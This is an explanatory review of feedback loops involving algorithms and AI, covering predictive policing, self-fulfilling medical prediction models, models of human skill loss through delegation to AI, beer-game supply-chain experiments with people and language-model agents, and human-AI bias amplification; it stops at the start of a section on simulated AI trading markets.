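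Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process with an urn, a container of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. A crime found there adds a ball of that colour to the urn, while crimes in the other area go unrecorded.

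If the two areas have the same amount of crime, an officer who chose between them by tossing a coin each morning would eventually collect about equal numbers of records from each. In the urn, however, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on the starting numbers. Starting with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, and nothing in the data would correct a lopsided result.

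If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of patrols going to B approaches 100%. When patrols are split evenly, 11 of every 21 new balls are black, the color that represents B. The extra black balls raise B's share of patrols, which raises its share of the next balls.

That result describes the infinite long run, though, and with such similar crime rates the urn approaches it extremely slowly. On the urn's average path, the number of black balls has to grow 2,048-fold before B gets twice as many patrols as A. Starting from five balls of each colour, this would take nearly 400 years of daily patrols. Over any realistic period, luck in the early draws matters more than the difference in crime.

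The process is faster when crime rates differ more between areas and when records disappear sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area's share of patrol time converged towards 100%.

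The examples so far use only crimes that patrols discover. Residents also report crimes, and in the model they do so at the true rate regardless of where patrols go. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the runaway loop shrinks to a modest bias. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, the formula in Ensign and colleagues then gives B 53.6% of patrols instead of nearly all of them, close to its 52.4% share of crime. For the two Oakland areas, the first gets 59.9% of patrols, compared with its 56.7% share of crime.

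The improvement depends on honest and even reporting, but Ensign and colleagues cite evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. Drug use, for instance, often has no victim to call the police. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used. It seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

The proposed remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% to area B, the police discard 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. The expected number of records kept is then 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate in A and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate in B. Both multipliers equal 0.09, so the new records are, on average, proportional to the crime rates. The police can also keep every record and give less weight to those from areas they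 patrol more often.

In the simulations, the corrected version of PredPol fluctuated around the right allocation. With equal crime rates and a 90–10 split, however, the police would discard the data on 82% of discovered crimes. The correction also assumes that officers are equally likely to notice and record a given crime in both areas. If they are stricter in A, the corrected data will still overstate crime there.

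### Evidence from police forces

Evidence for this loop in deployed systems is much weaker than the simulations might suggest. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation of predictive policing in the US by the news outlet The Markup, which reported that predictions for mostly white neighbourhoods were often lower than those for other neighbourhoods by a factor of ten or more. This is evidence of skewed predictions, but skewed historical records could produce the same pattern without feedback.

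Recent work on how the skew develops over time still relies on simulation. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, police were spread less evenly among neighbourhoods after about a year than on the first day. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, includes a policing case with synthetic crimes.

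A field test would vary patrols at random and check whether extra patrols in an area raise the crime later predicted there. It would need to separate crimes discovered by patrols from reported ones, and to allow for deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols can prevent crime, which would lower later predictions and make the feedback balancing. Without such measurements, the runaway loop is a plausible risk, but its gain in any real city is uncertain.

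### Accurate predictions that harm patients

The bank's stable prediction was accurate partly because it caused defaults. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same thing can happen in medicine, even without retraining. In its hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients but wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that uses tumour growth to predict survival, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because those patients tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

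As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive for six months. The new policy withholds treatment from the fast-growing group, whose survival drops to 20%, so 20 more patients die within six months. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened.

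A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual survival rates, would reveal the change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if it did not change treatment in any way that affected outcomes. But if the model were retrained, it would predict 20%, the hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and both measures would look good. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the harmful model would be performatively stable.

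The opposite mistake, abandoning a model that works, is also possible. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to the warnings and prevent the low blood pressure, the model seems to have overestimated the risk, and the hospital may abandon it. So a rise or fall in accuracy isn't good or bad in itself. Van Amsterdam and colleagues can tell whether a change is good or bad from the old treatment policy and the change in AUC, but only in a simple setting where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

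Balcarcel and colleagues also give an example that resembles a tipping point. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant recipients with severe lung failure. The hospital denies them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. A group with an initial prediction of 11% would have kept its access. Better ECMO technology might later raise the excluded group's true chance well above 10%, but the model would have no data from treated patients to reflect the improvement. The exclusion can then outlast its original cause, a form of hysteresis.

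These examples are hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues' numerical experiments use no patient data, but the conditions for such a loop exist in practice. Scotland has used a program called SPARRA since 2006 to predict emergency hospital admissions, and general practitioners (GPs) can look up their patients' scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a new version trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when an earlier version was already in use. If a GP's help had cut a patient's risk from 50% to 40%, the new version would tend to predict 40% for similar patients, and GPs might then offer them less help. The size of any such effect depends on how often GPs act on the scores and how well their help works.

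### What the loop biases

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by the part of the process that a decision changes.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Data under-represent some people |
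| Model | Which outcomes enter the training data | Police record crime only where they patrol | Data under-represent some cases, which skews the retrained model |
| Individual | The people judged | Recommended articles shift a reader's opinions | Data are accurate but reflect past unfairness |
| Feature | Measured traits | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurements misrepresent people |
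| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A higher interest rate causes a default | Recorded results misrepresent people |

Several feedback loops can operate at once. For example, a loan decision can change the applicant's finances, credit score and chance of repayment, as well as who applies next time and the bank's training data.

Feedback can worsen bias or correct it. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender system with 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, users left if they got no relevant recommendations, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. One group shrank from 504 members to 89. In another run, the system initially underestimated one group's interests, but the users' clicks supplied better information and the error disappeared.

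The classification also helps explain why a remedy for one loop may not work for another. Reweighting can help the police because patrols still visit both areas, so the data contain some crimes from each. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital's new records are complete and accurate, but none shows how a patient with a fast-growing tumour does with treatment, and reweighting can't supply that information. Both van Amsterdam and colleagues and Balcarcel and colleagues therefore recommend trials that randomly assign some hospitals or medical teams to use a model and others to work without it, then compare how their patients fare.

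## Models of growing reliance on AI and fading human skill

A doctor can override a model that withholds treatment from the wrong patients, and a trader can switch off a program that won't stop selling. These corrections are balancing feedback, and they depend on people who can still do the work themselves. People may lose that ability through a slow reinforcing loop. They hand tasks to AI because it does them better, get less practice, fall further behind the AI and hand over more. The loss may stay hidden until the AI fails and nobody can take over. (Arguments about "gradual disempowerment" extend the same worry to whole societies.)

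### Skill, delegation and the boundary between two outcomes

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who does many similar tasks. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect unaided work. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks the learner gives to an AI of skill a. The average error is (1 − θ)² for the learner's own work and (1 − a)² for the AI's. Skill and delegation change at the rates

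dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²].

In the first bracket, (1 − p)(1 − θ) is learning from practice and Δpθ is forgetting, with Δ setting its strength. When the AI makes smaller errors than the learner, the second bracket is positive and delegation rises. The constant κ sets how fast habits change, and the factors outside the brackets keep p and θ between 0 and 1.

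If the share of tasks delegated, p, stays fixed, skill settles at a single level, (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). With Δ = 2, a learner who delegates 30% of tasks ends up at a skill of 0.54, and one who delegates 40% at 0.43.

The difference becomes extreme once delegation responds to performance. The system then has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. Between them is a *saddle*, a balance point that attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others. Both brackets are zero there, so θ = a and p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa). With a = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of 1/3. The paths that run exactly into the saddle form a boundary between the starting points that lead to full skill and those that lead to none.

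The table follows two learners who both start at a skill of 0.5, with κ = 3. The time units are arbitrary.

| Time | Starts by delegating 30% | Starts by delegating 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | skill 0.50, delegates 30% | skill 0.50, delegates 40% |
| 5 | skill 0.57, delegates 22% | skill 0.36, delegates 64% |
| 10 | skill 0.73, delegates 4% | skill 0.11, delegates nearly 100% |

At 30%, practice slightly outweighs forgetting, so the learner moves slightly ahead of the AI, delegates less and practises more. At 40%, forgetting outweighs practice, so the learner falls behind, delegates more and practises less. When Huang and Vishnoi added random noise to the delegation equation, most simulated learners still ended up where the boundary predicted.

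### Why better AI makes the loss likelier and harder to see

In this model, learners cut back on delegation only after they overtake the AI, and a better AI is harder to overtake. At an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 11%. Less skilled learners who delegate more than that end up losing all skill, including the learner in the table who started at 30% delegation and was previously heading for mastery. Huang and Vishnoi prove that for any starting point that includes some delegation, a good enough AI will tip the learner into dependence.

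The good outcome is still possible as long as the AI is imperfect, but from fewer starting points. Reversing a loss of skill also requires a much weaker AI than the one that caused it. The learner whose skill fell to 0.11 with an AI of skill 0.5 would not begin to delegate less until the AI's skill dropped below 0.11.

Delegation helps at first. A learner with a skill of 0.4 who gives 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5 cuts the average error from 0.36 to 0.33. Practising without AI, the same learner would reach a skill of 0.5 after 0.74 time units, and delegating would then no longer have an advantage. Matching an AI with a skill of 0.9 would take 10.9 time units, so the gains from delegating could last about fifteen times as long.

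Huang and Vishnoi prove that the advantage of delegating always ends, but only because they assume that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect. If people level off below the AI, delegating could permanently improve their output. Even in the model, the final loss of quality is tiny when the AI is good. A fully dependent learner with an AI of skill 0.9 has an average error of 0.01. The danger is that this error jumps to almost 1 when the AI stops working.

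Ordinary business figures wouldn't show that exposure. In the model from *The Capability Transfer* (2026), firms save on wages in every scenario, whether or not they still train enough skilled staff. However, firms that expect AI to fail have a reason to keep people in practice, and Huang and Vishnoi leave this reason out. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), Singh, Ghosh and Dai model this incentive and find that it weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Part of the benefit of keeping people in practice also goes to other employers when trained workers leave.

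The loop's strength in practice remains unknown. Huang and Vishnoi chose Δ = 2 and κ = 3 for illustration, and their one worked example of estimating such values uses made-up data.

### A reported collapse at 85% of expert ability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a much more specific claim. They report that human skill collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert ability, a level they say GPT-4 reached in March 2023. Their equations for human skill H, delegation D and AI skill K resemble Huang and Vishnoi's, but people also copy one another:

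dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δD].

The term δD represents social pressure to delegate, and the 0.01 lets people relearn a skill from nothing. In simulations of 100 people, average skill stayed above 0.8 when K was below 0.8. It fell to 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.05 at K = 0.95.

Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting using studies of students with GPT-4, doctors with AI-assisted colonoscopy, GPS users and airline pilots. They took one number from each field, such as a 21% decline over 12 weeks for the doctors. A formula with one adjustable rate can match any single decline exactly, so the match is not evidence for the model, as Park and colleagues concede. Their claim that the rates differ by a factor of about 25 compares a rate per session with a rate per month. They also treated the finding that 38% of pilots failed certain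 tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

Their main empirical test uses maths scores from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. With internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, the model fits 102 scores from 15 countries closely (R² = 0.946). But because recorded adoption replaces D, the test does not use the second equation. The first equation alone has no tipping point, just as Huang and Vishnoi's has none when delegation is fixed, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence for or against a threshold.

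The fit is also less impressive than it looks. Park and colleagues prefer their model to an exponential decline because it has 3 fitted parameters instead of 16. Fifteen of those 16 are starting levels, one per country, but their own model needs starting levels too, since no single value would suit both Finland and Indonesia. They compare the models by BIC, a score that penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. Counting the 15 starting levels would raise their model's BIC from 521 to about 590, well above the exponential model's 547.

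Internet adoption rose alongside many other changes, and the timing of the decline suggests at least one other cause. Average maths scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2003 and 2022. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) puts 15 of those points after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, maths scores fell by another 9 points and reading scores by 14 between 2022 and 2025, while science scores held steady. A general loss of skill through delegation doesn't easily explain that difference between subjects.

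The figure of 0.85 comes from the simulation. In the equations, the high-skill state survives until K = 1. Park and colleagues attribute the earlier collapse to random noise that pushes people across the boundary, but the starting point may matter as much. With their standard values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.85, the saddle is at a skill of 0.94 and a delegation of 9%. The simulated people start with less skill (about 0.8) and more delegation (about 10%), so even without noise they are already on the side of the boundary that leads to low skill. This calculation can't reproduce the 0.85 exactly, because the simulation also limits which tasks AI can do and the equations don't.

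If the starting point matters this much, the 0.85 threshold isn't a fixed property of AI. A more skilled or more cautious population would tip later. In Park and colleagues' sensitivity tests, the threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92, but those tests varied five other settings, not the starting skill.

The claim about 2023 rests on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. Dividing GPT-4's scores by those of human experts gives an average of 0.86. Park and colleagues also cite a lower estimate of its bar exam result, which brings the average back below the threshold, to 0.83. GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. These ratios are upper limits, because exam scores overstate how well an AI system does a whole job. The model also doesn't predict when a collapse would follow, because its time steps have no fixed length.

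Park and colleagues also describe the collapse as practically irreversible. They estimate that if all AI were removed, skill would need about 2,000 steps to recover from zero to 0.5. That figure matches the initial speed of relearning, 1/(0.05 × 0.01), but relearning speeds up as skill returns, and solving their equation gives about 92 steps. Under full delegation, skill takes about the same time to fall from 0.8 to 0.05. In this model, skill stays low mainly because people keep delegating. Even this faster recovery would be far too slow to help in an emergency that lasts an afternoon.

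### Compulsory practice and other remedies

Park and colleagues recommend making people do a fixed share of tasks without AI. At K = 0.9, people who start with a skill of 0.8 fall to 0.16 with no rule and to 0.31 with a 20% share, which preserves 92% more skill. Only a 40% share keeps skill above 0.5, which they treat as the minimum for resilience. AI failures also force people to practise. In separate simulations, making the AI unavailable a quarter of the time raised skill from 0.13 to 0.35.

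Huang and Vishnoi's equations can be used to estimate how much required practice would remove the dependent outcome entirely. The requirement would have to keep delegation below its level at the saddle, because practice then eventually lifts everyone above the AI's skill. With Δ = 2, people would have to do more than two thirds of tasks themselves if the AI's skill is 0.5, and 89% if it is 0.8. If forgetting were ten times weaker, 44% would be enough for the AI with skill 0.8. A sensible quota therefore depends on how fast skill decays, which nobody has measured well.

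Huang and Vishnoi study three other remedies:

- **Making delegation more costly.** For an AI of skill 0.8, adding 0.21 to the perceived error of each delegated task makes it only as attractive as an AI of skill 0.5. The saddle moves back from 11% delegation to a third.
- **Penalising AI-written work.** This is weaker under their penalty formula. Even if teachers caught every case, an AI of skill 0.8 would still be as attractive as one of skill 0.55.
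- **Cutting reliance faster when the AI does worse.** This helps only people who are already better than the AI, since for everyone else the AI does better on average.

Some employers already have rules of this kind. Singh and colleagues list AI-free settings, a minimum number of unaided cases before workers get access to AI, and a requirement to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. The last rule gives people practice on tasks where they also use AI. Neither model can represent it, because both treat each task as either delegated or not.

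### Telling a threshold from gradual decline

Delegation doesn't always erode skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. In their basic versions, both models assume that delegation can only lower skill, so they may leave out something important, such as what people practise with the time they save.

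Where skill does decline, the average can't show whether individuals cross a threshold, because it falls smoothly if they cross at different times. A split into skilled and unskilled groups doesn't prove there is a threshold either, because people differ to begin with. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) derives such a spread in skill partly from differences in how well people use AI.

A randomised experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would take people of equal skill and have some practise without AI for several months while others use it freely. Everyone would then get the same access to AI and choose how much to use it. If decline is gradual and has one resting level, the groups should converge. If there is a threshold between the groups, they should continue to diverge. In that case, repeating the experiment with a better AI should tip people who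 delegated less at the start.

The researchers would have to measure skill on randomly chosen tasks done without AI, because people may keep the tasks they find easy and delegate the rest. The trial would also have to be long, because change is slow near the boundary. In the table of two learners, the one who started at 30% had gained only 0.07 in skill by time 5, so a short trial could miss the threshold.

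## Experiments with people: delay, bias and lost skill

Researchers have tested parts of these feedback loops in short experiments. They have put people in charge of systems with delays, paired them with a biased AI, and measured how well they work after the AI is removed. No one has yet run an experiment long enough to show whether human skill declines gradually or drops sharply past a threshold.

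### The beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise from MIT in which four players run a supply chain. Customers order beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Beer arrives three or four weeks after a player orders it. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees customers' orders. Customers order four cases a week at first, then eight from week 5 on.

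In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, the working-paper version of a well-known 1989 article, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games played by 44 students and executives. The average team's costs were $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings, using only the information the players had, would have cost $204. The true gap was probably a little larger, because Sterman had records of 48 games but dropped those with serious bookkeeping errors, which the worst-performing teams tended to make more often.

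| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak orders (cases per week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |
| Week of the peak | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

Customers raised their orders by 4 cases a week, and the increase had grown to 28 by the time it reached the factory. Researchers call this growth in order swings up the supply chain the *bullwhip effect*.

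To see where it comes from, imagine a player who is 10 cases short and orders 10 extra. A week later the shelf is still 10 short, because the beer is on its way. A player who looks only at the shelf orders another 10, and 10 more the week after that, and eventually 30 cases arrive to fill a gap of 10. Sterman captured this with a rule:

orders = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on order).

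Here α is the share of the gap that a player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account. The rule explained 71% of the variation in players' orders on average. The averages were 0.26 for α and 0.34 for β, so players overlooked about two thirds of the beer already on order. Both numbers are 1 in the $204 benchmark. A player who counts everything on order can safely close the whole gap at once.

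One factory player had a correction strength (α) of 0.65 and a β of zero, meaning the player ignored cases already on order. With a three-week delay, α times the delay is 1.95, above the limit of about 1.57 for a stable delayed correction. The distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, the factory player's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 unwanted cases. A factory player in another team counted everything on order, and that player's orders swung less than the distributor's.

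Players mostly blamed the customers. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, and most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, though demand had been flat since week 5. A manager who believes demand collapsed will want better forecasts, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't help someone who forgets what is on order.

A surprise jump in demand does not explain the swings. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the distribution of demand in advance, and the swings remained. Letting players see one another's stock reduced the swings without removing them, but this result is less certain. In a 2023 replication at two US universities, the improvement was barely statistically significant at one and not significant at the other.

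### Language-model agents in the same chain

A language-model agent can give too little weight to goods on order, even though its prompt can state the number every round so that it doesn't forget it as a busy person might. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran chains of GPT and DeepSeek agents 32 times in each set-up, with random demand whose distribution the agents knew. Orders swung more at each step up the chain, and the agents, like people, gave less weight to goods on order than to goods in stock.

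The agents' orders swung less than people's, however. The median variance of orders was between 12 and 23, depending on the model, compared with 20 and 31 for human players at the two universities. The averages differ far more (29 to 58 for the agents, over 1,000 for both human groups) because a few people placed very large orders. Jiang and colleagues also found that replacing a single agent further up the chain with a stronger model lowered that agent's costs but raised the total, because the stronger agent was optimising against distorted information and its decisions raised its neighbours' costs.

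Whether AI agents achieve lower costs than people depends on the model. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with more than 100 students from 12 classes. Costs were roughly double the students' with the older GPT-4o mini, 33% lower than the students' with GPT-5 mini, and 77% lower with the small reasoning model Qwen-3 4B.

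Those are averages, and the same agents' results could vary widely between runs. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 and reached 8,644 in the worst run. Long and colleagues then held demand at four cases a week, so nothing outside the chain varied. Orders still differed between runs because of the models' own random variation. The chain amplified these differences, which were slight at the retailer and much larger at the factory, and they grew over time.

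Taking a majority vote over 100 answers for each order didn't solve this. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share, such as overreacting to a backlog, and any small differences that remain keep growing. Training Qwen-3 4B on simulated supply chains worked better, cutting its average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353.

This variability also makes small studies hard to trust. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested three small models in a related game and found that orders at the top of the chain varied 13 to 179 times as much as customer demand. But when Amar reran one game with the same model and demand, that ratio went from 8 to 134. Some of the apparent overreaction in the first runs came from the software, which had recorded failed calls to the model as orders of zero.

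The most recent models perform somewhere between a good rule and a human player. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested four of them in a supply chain where a typhoon might close the importer's port for three days. A first warning put the chance at 50%, and an update four days later changed it to 70% or 30%. The table shows average costs over ten demand sequences. The researchers chose how the two fixed rules respond to warnings, so the last row isn't evidence of how people would respond.

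| Who places the orders | Cost without a typhoon closure | Change in expected cost from the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that restores a target stock | 593 | −8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |
| Rule based on Sterman's players | 1,284 | −6 |

Accurate warnings raised the average cost of all four AI chains, although for the two GPT models the rise could be chance. Such warnings should help, or at worst make no difference, since a company can always ignore them. Three of the four chains ordered 1.8 to 3.3 times the extra stock needed to cover the expected shortage.

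Who stocked up mattered as well as how much. In the fixed-rule chain, a buffer equal to the expected shortage adds almost nothing to expected costs if only the importer holds it. If all four companies add the same buffer, expected costs rise by 63, because the retailer and wholesaler drain the importer's stock just before the port closes. In the same three AI chains, retailers and wholesalers did stock up, and their synchronised response to a shared warning used up the stock that the warning was supposed to protect. Joo and colleagues ran every company in a chain on the same model at low reasoning effort, so chains that mix models or use more careful agents might do better.

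### People who learn an AI's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI amplified a very small human bias. Fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these 5,000 judgements answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

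The network amplified the bias because the participants' judgements were noisy, with only 63% correct. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its bias was also 3 points. When they used random labels with the same 3-point bias, it classified every set as sad. If nothing in the pictures helps to predict a label, the most accurate strategy is to always guess the more common one.

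A new group of 50 people then judged 150 sets alone and 300 more alongside the network. On each of the 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. Working alone, they had said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first 50 rounds and 61.4% in the last 50.

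Glickman and Sharot used three control groups, also of 50 people each, to separate the effect of the AI's answers from the effect of believing that they came from an AI. The human answers came from people who had first studied the original group's judgements, as the network had. In two of the groups, the researchers mislabelled the source of the answers.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Average rise in "more sad" first answers | Switched after a disagreement |
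|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 6.4 points | 33% |
| AI | Person | 3.9 points | 17% |
| People | AI | 2.5 points | 32% |
| People | Person | 0.9 points (not significant) | 11% |

Participants deferred about a third of the time when they believed the other party was an AI, whether or not it was. What they learned depended more on the answers they saw than on whether they believed an AI had given them. The people in the control groups had said "more sad" only 55% of the time, so participants had less bias to pick up from them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would resist an equally biased human.

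A bias of 3 points in the first group became 15 in the network and 11 in the last rounds of the second group, which is a gain of almost 4 for one trip around the loop. All of the amplification happened in training the network, since people took on only about three quarters of the network's bias. With clean labels, the network would have passed on the original 3 points unchanged, and the gain would have been below 1. This estimate is rough because participants' bias was still rising when the experiment ended, but it suggests that the quality of the training data determines whether such a loop grows.

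In another task, the effect on people was much weaker. Participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated it by 25 points. Their estimates drifted up by about 2 points, or 5 in a longer follow-up. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the same learning can also correct errors. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally large.

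Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial-scale system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of the "financial managers" in its pictures. After seeing them, participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

These experiments also show a balancing force, as the original 50 participants became less biased without any help. They said "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% afterwards. Nobody has tested whether people who learned a bias from the AI would lose it in the same way once the AI was gone.

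### Skill after working with AI

The delegation models assume that people who hand work to AI learn less from practice and forget what they knew. A classroom experiment reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) bears on the first assumption. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not answers, or with only their notes and textbooks.

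During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. When everyone then took an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as them. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a later paper on teacher training, says the tutor "largely avoided this harm".

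The tutor group's huge lead in practice vanished in the exam, so practice scores were a poor guide to learning in both AI groups. The chatbot students learned the new material less well than their classmates, but they hadn't lost a skill they already had. The exam came soon after the practice, so it can't show whether they caught up later.

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which they search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting adenomas in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in 1,443 patients, during the three months before and the three months after the change. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4%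 of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after it. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

A fall of a fifth in three months would be alarming if AI caused it, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. After the change, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. This allows a fair test of the AI tool, but it can't isolate deskilling because the doctors in both arms had been using AI.

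Other changes that winter could therefore have contributed, such as a different mix of patients during a pandemic wave. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so even a modest shift in patients' ages would affect the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detection after AI was introduced, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. Doctors might also have been as skilled as ever but searched less carefully on days without AI. Such a change of habit would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

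Other evidence points against deskilling. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues of AI-assisted colonoscopy and calls its results "a reassuring signal". Deskilling among experienced doctors is plausible, but a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence for it.

### Where the loops remain open

Of these experiments, only the beer game runs a full feedback loop, in which players' orders come back to them as shortages and gluts. The others test only part of a loop. Glickman and Sharot showed that a network can amplify human bias and that people then learn the amplified bias, but they didn't train a second network on the judgments of those newly biased people. Bastani and colleagues showed that a chatbot can reduce learning, but they didn't show that students who have learned less go on to rely on chatbots more, which is an assumption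 in the delegation models.

None of these studies shows a tipping point. Sterman stopped the games after about 36 weeks, and a typical swing took 21 weeks, so it isn't clear whether the swings would have died out. The colonoscopy study compares only averages, so it can't show whether individual doctors crossed a threshold.

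## Simulated markets with AI traders and advisers

In a simulated market, agents' trades move the price, and the agents see the new price before they trade again, so the simulation includes the whole feedback loop. Three studies from the autumn of 2026 used such markets to estimate how AI traders or advisers would affect share prices. The results of two of them seem to conflict. In one, the chance of a crash rises from 2% to 100% as the number of agents increases from 100 to 300. In the other, losses grow slowly as more people use AI advisers, with no sudden jump.

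### A fake headline

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, by Wang and Saxena, first measures how three language models trade. The researchers prepared 108 market snapshots and showed each one three times to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. In every snapshot, the model managed 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil and could buy, sell or hold. The snapshots differed in the price change over the previous five minutes, from −6% to +6%, and in whether the position was new or had already lost 3%. Half also included an unsourced report that the US financial regulator was investigating the company's accounts.

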